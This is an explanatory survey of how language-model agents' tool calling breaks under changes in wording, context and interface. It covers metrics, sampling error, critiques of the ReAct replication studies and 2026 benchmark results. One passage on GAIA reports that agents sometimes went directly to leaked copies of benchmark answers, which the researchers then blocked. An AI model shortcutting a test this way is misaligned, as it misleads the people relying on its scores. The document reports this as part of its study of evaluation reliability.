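# Fragility of prompt-based tool use in language-model agents under changes in wording, context and interface

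## How language models call tools, and how fragility is measured

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a search engine or a database. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next step. People use agents to repair code, serve customers and navigate websites. The model gets most of its information about its tools as text, including instructions, a description of each tool, sometimes a few solved examples, and a record of the calls so far. An agent is fragile when a change in that text or in the tools makes it fail at a task it could do before.

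### One request, from text to tool and back

The software around the model is called the harness. It builds the prompt, runs the tool calls and returns the results to the model. The model's context is all the text in its input at a given moment.

Suppose a user types: put half an hour with Dana in my calendar, Thursday at ten. The harness does not pass this on alone. It adds the developer's instructions, which had better include today's date, and a tool definition for every tool on offer. A definition has a name, a description and a schema, which is the formal list of the tool's arguments with their types and allowed values. For a calendar it might look like this:

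```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Adds an event to the user's calendar. Returns an error if the slot is busy.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": {"type": "string"},
      "start": {"type": "string", "description": "Local time, e.g. 2026-12-10T10:00"},
      "minutes": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["title", "start", "minutes"]
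  }
}
```

The model has no direct line to the calendar. It can only write, and when its text has the shape of a call, the harness treats it as one:

```json
{"name": "create_event",
 "arguments": {"title": "Dana", "start": "2026-12-10T10:00", "minutes": 30}}
```

The harness parses this, checks it, runs the real calendar function with those arguments and adds the outcome to the context:

```json
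{"status": "created", "event_id": "ev_4821"}
```

The program then runs the model again on the definitions, request, call and result, and the model writes either another call or a reply to the user. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the same cycle, which repeats as many times as the task needs. Small changes to the instructions can cause errors. If today's date is removed, for example, the model has to guess which Thursday the user means, and it may write a well-formed call with a date that is a week off.

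The model also has to learn the format of a call. In early agents, the developer described the format in the prompt, writing something like "to use a tool, write Action, then the tool's name and its arguments", added a worked example or two, and programmed the harness to search the output for that pattern. With native function calling, the model learns the format during training. OpenAI places the tool definitions in the system message, the standing instructions at the top of the context, "in a syntax the model has been trained on".

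The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the model still receives the tool definitions as text. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows that the company's software builds a prompt from formatting instructions, the definitions and the developer's own prompt, in that order. Unless something constrains the output, the model is only following a learned convention, as Ronacher (2026) puts it in *Better Models*. Training teaches the model the general format of a call but not a specific tool such as `create_event`, which it may be seeing for the first time. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance", though it gives no figures for this.

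With either method, the model can produce arguments in the wrong form. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number 2 but receives the word "two". A developer can ask for valid arguments, reject invalid ones and let the model retry, or use constrained decoding to prevent the model from producing invalid ones.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a score. In the algorithm that *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) describes, a checker reads the output so far and determines which tokens the schema allows next. A mask removes all the others, the software samples from what remains, and the cycle repeats until the output ends. For example, if the schema requires a number after `"minutes":`, the mask allows digits and blocks a quotation mark. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) distinguishes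 this from prompting, which can make an illegal token less likely, whereas a mask gives it zero probability. The mask guarantees only the form of the output, so a constrained model can still book the wrong day. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this method as "strict" mode, and it ended malformed edits in at least one coding tool.

Many tools now come from outside the harness, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for offering them. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), sets the format of the messages that list and call a server's tools, and the fields of a tool definition. The description is free text, so two calendar servers can both comply and still describe the same function in quite different words.

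### What changes, and whether the meaning survives

A change of wording alters the phrasing of the request, the instructions or a tool's description. A change of context alters the material around them, such as the worked examples, the history of earlier calls or a note the agent saved in a previous session. A change of interface alters the tool itself, for example by replacing `minutes` with `duration_hours` or requiring a time zone in the start time. Names belong to both wording and interface, because the model reads a name such as `create_event` as a word and the harness has to match it as a string.

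Not all researchers use this division. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) separate the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier and the tool contract. They alter one at a time by removing information or by adding irrelevant or false information.

Changes also differ in whether they preserve meaning, that is, whether the task and its correct outcome stay the same. If an agent books the meeting with `create_event` but fails with `add_calendar_entry`, the task is no harder, so the whole loss counts as fragility. If "Thursday" is deleted from the user's message, the right move may be to ask for the day, and a test that doesn't allow questions will mark a careful agent as a bad one. Xu and colleagues avoid this with a simulated user who supplies the missing fact when the agent asks for it. A change can also make the tool's description false. If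 the description gives durations in minutes but the calendar uses hours, an agent that trusts the description can book a thirty-hour meeting instead of a thirty-minute one. Whether that is the agent's fault depends on what it could have noticed in the result.

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on tasks that each required a single tool call. The models succeeded on 97.9% of the unaltered tasks. Renaming the tools reduced this to 93.0%, making their descriptions vaguer reduced it to 92.7%, and removing evidence from the tools' output reduced it to 14.2%. Pooling these results would exaggerate the agents' fragility, because much of the last drop came from removing information needed for the answer. A human annotator who reviewed 60 of the altered outputs judged the answer at least partly recoverable from all of those with light removal, 70% of those with moderate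 removal and 35% of those with heavy removal. Missing information probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the best model scored only 27.8%, compared with 68.3% for the annotator, although the annotator's figure includes partial answers.

### Points, percentages and ratios

Fragility can be measured by comparing an agent's success rate before a change, C, with its rate after the change, P. The simplest measure is the drop in points, C − P, which *AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports for 21 models under 22 kinds of change, each measured against its own starting score. The relative loss, 100(C − P)/C, gives the drop as a percentage of the original success rate. Xu and colleagues prefer it because a weak model has few points to lose and would otherwise look robust. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines the robustness ratio as P/C, capped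 at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% has a drop of 8 points, a relative loss of 10% and a robustness ratio of 0.90.

The choice between absolute and relative measures can reverse a conclusion about which tasks are more fragile. Xu and colleagues found that average performance across ten models fell from 70.3% to 55.0% on banking, consulting and law tasks, and from 25.0% to 18.4% on tasks using everyday software. The drop was larger for the professional tasks in percentage points (15.3 against 6.6), but larger for the software tasks as a share of the starting score (26.4% against 21.8%).

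None of these numbers means much without its sampling error. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score s on n tasks as √(s(1 − s)/n). A score of 80% on 25 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/25) = 0.08, or 8 points. The drop in the example, from 20 passes to 18, is no bigger than that. If the two scores came from separate sets of 25 tasks, the standard error of their difference would be about 12 points.

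Capping the robustness ratio at 1 also biases it downward in small tests. If a change has no effect, P/C still varies around 1 by chance, and the cap lowers values above 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged. With two independent runs on 25 tasks and a true success rate of 80% in both, the average capped ratio is about 0.95, so a ratio of 0.95 from a test this small is consistent with no effect.

Xu and colleagues use 25 tasks per benchmark, which is not an unusually small number, and run each task in 12 altered versions, giving 300 altered runs per model. These runs are not independent, because an agent will tend to fail several versions of a task that is hard for it. Miller found that accounting for this kind of clustering can triple the standard error.

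### Why paired tasks and repeated runs help

The easiest improvement is to run the same tasks before and after the change and compare the results task by task. In the example of two lost passes, if two tasks flipped from pass to fail and the other 23 came out as before, the standard error of the 8-point drop is about 5 points. If five tasks flipped to fail and three flipped to pass, the drop is still 8 points, but the standard error is about 11. Pairing the results removes the variation caused by differences in difficulty between tasks. Even so, if flips in either direction were equally likely, two flips would go the same way half the time.

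Some tasks switch between pass and fail even when nothing in the setup changes, because models sample their output and can act differently on each run. Bjarnason and colleagues (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of three models on a set of software-repair tasks. The score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. The standard deviation stayed above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness from sampling. A reported loss of two or three points from single runs could easily be random variation.

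Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from variation between runs, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. If the chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%, as Miller assumes, two runs per task cut the variance by a third compared with one run, four cut it by half, and no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds. Averaging works best combined with pairing, which compares models task by task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the gap needed to tell two models apart on 164 programming problems when both solve about half. The gap must be 11 percentage points with unpaired single runs, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

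Repeating runs does not add tasks, however. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one set-up that led another by an average of 0.054 over five tasks. Its lead on one task was 0.300, which adds 0.060 to the average, more than the entire average lead. Each set-up ran each task three times, and the paper correctly combines the repeats into one score per task, which leaves five observations.

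### How small losses compound

Most agent tasks take many calls, so a drop in reliability too small to notice in a single call can make the whole task much more likely to fail. If each call succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and nothing repairs them, a task of N calls succeeds with probability p^N. Over 20 calls, 99% reliability per call gives a task success rate of about 82%, and 97% gives about 54%. A rewording that lowers reliability per call by those two points would thus lower task success by 27 points. A test of single calls would need nearly 400 calls under each condition to distinguish the two-point drop from chance.

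Both assumptions are doubtful, and the direction of the error they introduce is not obvious. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs in simulated web services. Success on the 20-job chains was 33 points higher than the product of the success rates on the separate jobs. Some of that gap may come from the benchmark's design. The links between jobs are sparse and successful runs needed a median of only 14 calls, so the formula counts steps that agents could skip. Errors were also unevenly spread along the chain. Excluding chains that no model passed, 77% of failing runs brought the services to the correct final state and went wrong only in delivering the answer.

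*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues instead that success decays faster than independent errors would predict. Its clearest case is Qwen3 30B, which solved 75.8% of short tasks. Independent errors would predict 33% on tasks four times as long, but it solved 22.2%. The average across the paper's ten models, however, fell less than the same calculation predicts, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on the longer ones, rather than to about 34%. The formula is a reasonable first guess at what a small loss per call might do, but it does not reliably predict how a particular agent will perform.

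The effect of an error depends heavily on whether agents repair it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the original error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. A language model did the tracing, and the sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered, because it contains only failures.

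## ReAct: changing the worked examples in a simulated household

Early agents learned the format of a tool call from worked examples in the prompt. In the best known of these agents, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a language model writes actions, which the harness carries out, and short passages of reasoning, called thoughts. With two solved tasks in its prompt, the agent beat a system trained on 100,000 expert solutions for each type of task, and the researchers credited the thoughts. In 2024 another group changed the solved tasks, and success fell below 7% on all four models they tested. They concluded that the models had been copying similar examples rather than reasoning. Their results support this conclusion better for some models than for others.

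### How ReAct plays a household game

The test that matters here is ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent controls a robot in a simulated house. It has six types of task: put an object somewhere, put it there after cleaning, heating or cooling it, put two objects somewhere, and examine an object under a lamp. A house can have more than 50 locations, and the agent sees what is in a place only after going there, so much of the work is searching. A shortened run in ReAct's format might look like this:

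```
Your task is to: put a clean mug in shelf.
> think: I need a mug first. Mugs are often on a countertop, so I will start there.
OK.
> go to countertop 1
On the countertop 1, you see a mug 2, and a spoon 1.
> take mug 2 from countertop 1
You pick up the mug 2 from the countertop 1.
> think: It has to be clean, so the sink comes next and then the shelf.
OK.
> go to sinkbasin 1
On the sinkbasin 1, you see nothing.
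> clean mug 2 with sinkbasin 1
You clean the mug 2 using the sinkbasin 1.
> go to shelf 1
On the shelf 1, you see nothing.
> put mug 2 in/on shelf 1
You put the mug 2 in/on the shelf 1.
```

The model writes the lines that start with `>`. If a line starts with `think:`, the harness returns "OK." and nothing in the house changes; it treats any other line as a command to the game. Thoughts stay in the context along with the game's responses. In the paper's notation, the agent chooses from A ∪ L, where A is the set of game commands and L is the space of language. A thought from L only extends the context from c_t to c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought), so it can help only by improving what the model writes later.

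For each task type, Yao and colleagues took three games from the training set and wrote out solutions with thoughts. A prompt contained two of the three, followed by the new game. Choosing two of three in either order gives six prompts per type, and they ran all six on 134 unseen games with PaLM-540B, a Google model. For comparison they ran the same examples with the thoughts removed, a version they call Act. (They missed at least one: the Act example printed in the paper still contains a thought.)

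ReAct solved 71% of the games with its best set of prompts, 57% on average and 48% with its worst set. Act solved 45% with its best set, and BUTLER, which was trained on expert solutions, solved 37%. GPT-3 reached 78.4% with the ReAct prompts that had worked best for PaLM. According to Yao and colleagues, agents without thoughts failed to break a goal into parts or lost track of what they had already done. The content of the thoughts also seemed to matter, since ReAct's best score fell to 53% when the researchers limited thoughts to the overall goal and the current subgoal.

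The ReAct paper also describes the method as robust to the choice of prompt, since even its worst set of examples beat Act's best. But the six sets came from the same three solved games per type, and their scores still ranged over 23 points. If all six had been equally good, chance would have produced a range of about 11 points at most. The scores by task type suggest that the examples mattered even more for Act. Weighting the paper's best score for each type by the number of games gives about 76% for ReAct and 64% for Act. Different examples seem to have been best for different types, and choosing them type by type would probably have cut ReAct's lead from 26 points to about 12. Choosing prompts by their test scores does inflate the results for both methods.

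### New examples for the same games

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested the ALFWorld prompts on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Instruct, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They report using all 134 games for the GPT-3.5 models and, to save money, 60 games (ten of each type) for the other two. They set the temperature to 0 and changed only the worked examples, not the new task or the game.

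The researchers changed the thoughts in the worked examples in several ways. They moved all the thoughts in an example to its beginning, and in one version also replaced specific names with phrases such as "the object". In other variations, they reversed the order of the statements within each thought or replaced every thought with placebo advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. They also inserted two failed commands into each example, with or without a thought explaining the failure.

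The rest concern the example tasks. The researchers replaced 36 names of objects and places with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet". They changed the destination of the example's object and added some pointless repeated steps. They removed the searching, so that the example agent went straight to the right object. They also took one or both examples from a different task type, or used six examples, one of each type. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

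| Worked examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Same, without specific names | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Thoughts reordered | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failed commands added | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
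| Failed commands explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| New goal location, pointless steps | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| No searching | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
| One example of each type | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One example from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Many of these differences are too small to interpret. For two scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points with 60 games each and about 6 points with 134, unless the scores can be compared game by game. Claude's drop from 56.6% to 50% amounts to four games. The journal version of the study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), adds 95% intervals, but their widths match a sample of 100 games for every model, so they are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude.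 The collapse in the last row is far larger than any of these errors.

### What the mismatched examples left out

Verma and colleagues call that collapse a key result. All six task types take place in the same kind of house and share up to 80% of their actions, so the researchers expected an agent that reasons to cope even when its examples showed another task type. None of the models did. The researchers infer that the models perform approximate retrieval, which means they find an example that resembles the task and imitate it.

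The task types don't share all their actions, which is a problem for this argument. ReAct's prompt has no list of commands, so only the examples show the model that the game expects something like `heat potato 1 with microwave 1`. The researchers paired the types arbitrarily. Tasks of putting an object somewhere came with examples of examining an object under a lamp, which don't require the `put` command. Cleaning tasks came with cooling examples, heating tasks with putting examples, cooling tasks with put-two examples, and examining tasks with cleaning examples. In these five pairings, which cover 117 of the 134 games, the examples lack a command that the new task needs, so the change removed information as well as similarity. Only the put-two tasks, which make up the other 17 games, came with examples that showed every command they needed, in this case heating examples.

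When an action fails for any reason, the game returns "Nothing happens.", which gives an agent little help in finding a missing command. *AutoPlan* (2023) lists several possible mistakes, including leaving out an object's number, standing in the wrong place and reaching into a closed cabinet, and supplies a specific message for each. Without such messages, an agent with the right plan but the wrong phrasing gets the same response as one with no plan, and a person new to the game might also do badly.

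Missing commands don't explain every failure. The researchers also gave GPT-3.5-Instruct examples of putting one object somewhere and asked it to put two there. Success fell from 52% to 9%, although the examples showed every command it needed and the agent only had to repeat the procedure. If the test used all 17 put-two games, that is a drop from about nine successes to one or two, which is hard to attribute to chance. When the agent was given heating examples for the one-object task, success fell from 18% to zero, but on 24 games that would be a loss of only about four successes. The put-two result is good evidence for the retrieval reading, because the examples end as soon as one object is in place and a model that imitates them closely has nothing to follow after that.

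The row with one mismatched example helps separate the two explanations, because the matching example restores all the commands. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude did about as well in this row as with the original prompt, as expected if they had mainly lacked commands. GPT-4 lost four games out of 60. GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 44.7% to 17.9%, so an irrelevant example hurt that model even next to a relevant one. With one example of every type, none of the three models that had room for the prompt lost much. However, the researchers had placed the matching example last after finding that this position worked best for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

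Neither version of the paper includes a test that keeps the mismatched examples but adds a list of the legal commands to the prompt. If success recovered, that would mean the examples had mostly been showing the model which commands it could use.

Bhambri and colleagues print some of the agent's thoughts from two failed attempts to put a pencil on a shelf. With examples of the wrong type, the agent found the pencil, went from shelf to shelf writing that it could find no place for it, and eventually noted that no household members were available to assist. With the original examples, which show the `put` command, the agent also wandered between shelves, taking an empty shelf as a reason to look for another one. Not knowing the command may have contributed to the first failure, but the second suggests that it may not have been the only cause.

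The synonym test has a more basic flaw, which is visible in the prompt printed in both versions of the paper. A careless find-and-replace changed "pen" to "ballpointpen" and "pot" to "saucepan" inside longer words, so the example agent types `oballpointpen refrigerator 1` and finds a "saucepanato". An agent that copies this command can't open anything. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall from 27.6% to 1.6% therefore doesn't show that it needs the exact names of objects, since the examples also taught it a broken command. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude apparently coped with both the synonyms and the garbled words. Claude lost only four games, and Instruct scored 47.6%, against 44.7% with the original prompt. The journal version changes that 44.7% to 50.7%, which turns Instruct's small gain into a small loss, but neither difference means much.

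Examples can also teach an agent how to search. When the researchers removed the searching from the examples, the scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude fell by between 5 and 13 points. Such drops would be expected if the models had learned from the examples to check places one by one, but each drop is within about one and a half standard errors. GPT-4's score more than doubled.

Retrieval and reasoning also overlap. Even with the original examples, the agent has to adapt what it has seen to a different house with the objects in different places. The experiments show that it often failed to adapt to changes a person would find trivial, such as having to do the same thing twice. But failing to guess an undocumented command doesn't show that a model can't plan.

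### Thoughts that help one model and hurt another

Moving the thoughts to the start of each example raised success by 17 to 20 points on the three OpenAI models, and placebo thoughts made little difference to the two GPT-3.5 models. Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the interleaving nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance.

Claude is an exception. It did better with the original ReAct examples than with any of the altered thoughts, and the placebo cut its score from 56.6% to 30%, a loss of 16 games out of 60, or about three standard errors. The researchers report this decline, but they draw a conclusion about language models in general, when on this evidence the effect of altering the thoughts depends on the model.

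In the journal version, Bhambri and colleagues add the comparison with Act that was missing from the first version. They also assign the earlier GPT-4 results to the model's March 2023 release and add results for the June 2023 release, gpt-4-0613.

| Model | Act (no thoughts) | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 70 | 26.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 |

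Adding thoughts to the examples lowered GPT-4-0613's score by more than 43 points. The paper's abstract describes the influence of the thoughts as minimal, which does not fit such a large drop. For the other three models, the differences are at most about one and a half standard errors, with two in ReAct's favour and one against.

This comparison also changes how to interpret the result for failed commands. The researchers present it as a test of weaker guidance, and the OpenAI models' scores rose when they added failed commands to the example. But the printed example contains no thoughts, so Act is the fairer baseline. Compared with Act, GPT-4-0613 scored 10 points lower and the others scored 3 to 10 points higher. Much of the apparent benefit of seeing mistakes may have come from removing the thoughts.

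Why would thoughts do harm? Verma and colleagues found that the command following a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and about 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. One possibility is that writing a sentence of prose makes a model more likely to continue in prose, where the game accepts only exact commands. The paper has no test of this. It does have several other signs that format was a large part of the trouble:

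- All the Claude models scored zero with the original prompt. Opus worked only after the researchers added an instruction to write one action at a time and nothing else.
- The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo to 1%, averaged over six runs of the 134 games.
- GPT-4o scored zero with every set of examples in the journal version, because it put explanations in front of its commands. The researchers decided against a more tolerant parser, to treat all models alike.

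A strict parser is a legitimate choice, but its scores don't distinguish a formatting habit from an inability to plan. In *StateAct*, Rozanov and Rei (2024) used ReAct's examples in a different harness, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, solved 68% of the games. GPT-3.5 solved 64% with ReAct and 41% with Act, so adding thoughts raised its score by 23 points, whereas Bhambri and colleagues found that thoughts lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by 7. The two groups used different releases of the model, and Rozanov and Rei corrected some minor errors in the examples. Any of these differences might account for the 36-point gap between Rozanov and Rei's 64% and the 27.6% reported by Verma and colleagues. This unintended gap is larger than those produced by most of the variations in the first table.

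Yao and colleagues also report limited direct evidence that thoughts can steer an agent. In a failing run, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. Because this was a single run and the hints supplied new information, it shows only that the model can use what the thoughts contain.

The journal version repeats the experiments on the agent's thoughts in WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent searches a catalogue and buys a product that fits a request. The original ReAct solved 40% of these tasks with PaLM, and Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report 35.8% with GPT-3 on the code page for *ReAct*. Bhambri and colleagues got between 1% and 7% with ReAct in their main comparison, and no variation scored above 8% with any model. They suggest that scores were low because their randomly chosen requests had less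 in common with the example. But the original prompt also used one fixed example for 500 different requests, so something else in the set-up may have gone wrong. With scores this low, the test can hardly show whether the thoughts matter.

### Reruns on newer models

*Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) also reports difficulty reproducing ReAct's original results, and compares small open models instead. The doubts extend to other systems that borrowed ReAct's prompts, such as Reflexion, an agent that writes itself notes after failed attempts.

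Format still causes problems for models released after 2024. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compared ReAct with three other methods on ALFWorld. It gives no ReAct scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 because they wrote malformed commands and got stuck repeating them. Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, solved 61% of the games with ReAct, only slightly more than PaLM's average in 2022. It solved 96% of the simplest put tasks but 38% of the cooling tasks. The same model solved 97% of the games with the paper's own method, which suggests that its low ReAct score is due more to the prompting than to the model's limits.

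Training on solved games doesn't always stop the repetition either. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model trained to imitate solutions issued a `put` command that failed, then repeated it for more than 30 steps until the run ended. Another model, trained both to imitate solutions and to judge alternative actions, made a similar mistake several times before it found a command that worked. These are two selected runs, so they show that the behaviour still occurs but not how often.

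Two parts of the original dispute are now mostly of historical interest. Current models learn in training to reason between actions, so developers no longer need worked examples for this, and where to put the thoughts in an example has become a minor question. The examples are also no longer the only guide to the available actions, because agents now get tool definitions. Even in ALFWorld a researcher can list the commands, as *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) does in one of its prompts. The collapse with mismatched examples comes from models of 2023 and 2024 that had no such list, and it would be a mistake to expect a drop of that size from an agent that has one. These experiments can't show whether current agents still imitate an unhelpful example when they also have good documentation.

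The command list in that 2025 prompt differs from ReAct's 2022 examples in one command, using `move (object) to (receptacle)` where the examples use the form `put (object) in/on (receptacle)`. An agent that copied the examples would therefore write a command that isn't on the list whenever it tried to place an object, which five of the six task types require.

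## Current agents given reworded or incomplete instructions

Current agents rarely need worked examples, but they still take each task from a user's message, and users type carelessly and leave things out. Two studies from 2026 measured how changes to these messages affect agents' scores. Rabanser and colleagues reworded requests while trying to keep their meaning. Xu and colleagues removed information, added irrelevant text or introduced errors. In both studies, some models' scores barely fell, while others fell by a third or more. Stronger models tended to lose less, though neither study included enough models to establish this.

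### Requests retyped in a hurry

The Princeton study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline tasks of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running code. An answer passes only if it matches the reference answer. In the airline tasks, the agent serves a simulated customer and passes if the booking database ends up in the right state. Another group had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the remaining 26.

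The paper's protocol ran each original task five times. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also wrote five paraphrases of each task with the typos, abbreviations and missing capitals of a hurried user. One formal question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". In τ-bench, the simulated customer kept this casual style throughout the conversation.

On GAIA, the robustness ratio for these paraphrases ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 across the 15 models, with a median of 0.82, according to *Benchmark*, a page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The table shows GPT-5.5 and four Google models, whose scores HAL's *Provider* lists by model name.

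| Model | GAIA score, original wording | Robustness ratio, paraphrases | Approximate loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.88 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.86 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.82 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.69 | 14 |

Rabanser and colleagues call the improvement in the newest models modest. Google's Pro model went from 0.82 to 0.86, but its loss in points grew slightly because the newer version started with more successes. A score from one run of 165 questions has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The 14-point loss of Gemini 2.5 Flash is therefore too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the top three rows could be.

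Some of the loss may come from errors in the paraphrases. The only clean-up the paper describes removes stray formatting and discards anything under ten characters, which would not catch a paraphrase that dropped a detail. If the original question asks for an answer in thousands and the paraphrase doesn't, an agent can find the right number and still fail. Errors can also make a task easier. One of the printed paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower question mentions France and asks directly for the population of Paris, which reveals most of what the agent was supposed to work out.

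GAIA's answers are also on the web. Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that agents sometimes went straight to copies of them, and that the researchers blocked the common copies for the final version of the study. If agents could still reach other copies, an agent that searched for a question's exact words would find the answer more easily with the original wording than with a paraphrase, which would look like sensitivity to wording in the results.

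Most recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when their instructions were paraphrased. In Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of the airline tasks, and the ratio of its accuracy on paraphrased instructions to its accuracy on the originals was 1.00. GPT-5.2, released four months earlier, completed 60.3% and had a ratio of 0.87 in Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its loss of about eight points, or two tasks out of 26, is too small to show that the newer model is more robust. Even the lowest ratio in an earlier set of 13 models, 0.74 in Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, means a loss of only about three tasks.

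Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks leave less room for misreading. A reworded request still leads to the same few tool calls, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can start a different web search. This is plausible, but the study also used a different harness for each benchmark, a ReAct-style loop for GAIA and ordinary tool calling for τ-bench, so it can't separate the effect of the task from that of the harness.

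Some evidence suggests that the harness affects robustness. *The Jagged Frontier* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a robustness test on software-repair tasks in which Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in one harness and 5.5 in another. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.8 points in the first and about 1.0 in the second, so which model lost less depended on the harness.

### Near-perfect scores on faults and formats

The Princeton researchers also made tool calls fail and changed the format of tools and data. Nearly all the models did well. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models had a ratio of at least 0.95 when tool calls failed, and all 15 had at least 0.91 when formats changed. The paper calls it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures but have trouble with reworded instructions.

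The result is less surprising because few faults reached the agent. According to the paper's pseudocode, the software picks 20% of calls for a fault, then retries each of these up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees an error on only about 2% of its calls, and it can then repeat the call itself. The format changes were also mild. For example, an argument called `reservation_id` becomes `reservationId`, but the tool definition changes with it, so the agent only has to read the new definition.

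An agent can have a high ratio and still behave inconsistently, because the ratio compares two averages. It can fail tasks it passed before, pass others it failed, and still score 1.00. Princeton HAL's *Agent* gives GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.95 on GAIA but a consistency score of only 0.61. One part of the consistency score measures whether repeated runs of the same task agree. It is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that pass. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and an even split scores 0. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.60 on this part, so at least 40% of the GAIA questions must have had both passing and failing runs, even with the wording unchanged.

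GPT-5.5 scored 0.829 on the same measure on τ-bench, where its paraphrase ratio was a perfect 1.00. If each of the 26 tasks was run three times, this score corresponds to mixed results on 5 of them. The paper states five runs per task, but the 79.5% success rate fits three runs (62 passes out of 78) and not five. A customer who rewords a request to this agent and gets a worse result may be seeing ordinary variation between runs.

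### Missing facts, extra text and errors

Paraphrasing a request tests whether an agent still acts as it did on the original. If the request lacks a necessary fact, the agent instead has to notice that the fact is missing, then look for it elsewhere or ask for it.

Xu and colleagues trace one such failure. The agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer, using the formula (X − Y) × Z, where X is the multiple of earnings at which the market values the buyer, Y is the multiple that the buyer pays for the target, and Z is the target's earnings. The correct answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars. The researchers deleted X from the notes of an earlier conversation but left it in two places in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent could have found X in the deck or asked the simulated user for it. Instead, it searched the deck only for the earnings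 and reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097 million dollars, which is the price of the target.

The full test, *AgentPerturb*, uses altered versions of professional tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark and everyday-software tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. Each altered version has something missing, irrelevant or incorrect in one kind of input, such as the user's request or the written procedure. One language model wrote the edits, and another checked that the goal was unchanged and the task still solvable.

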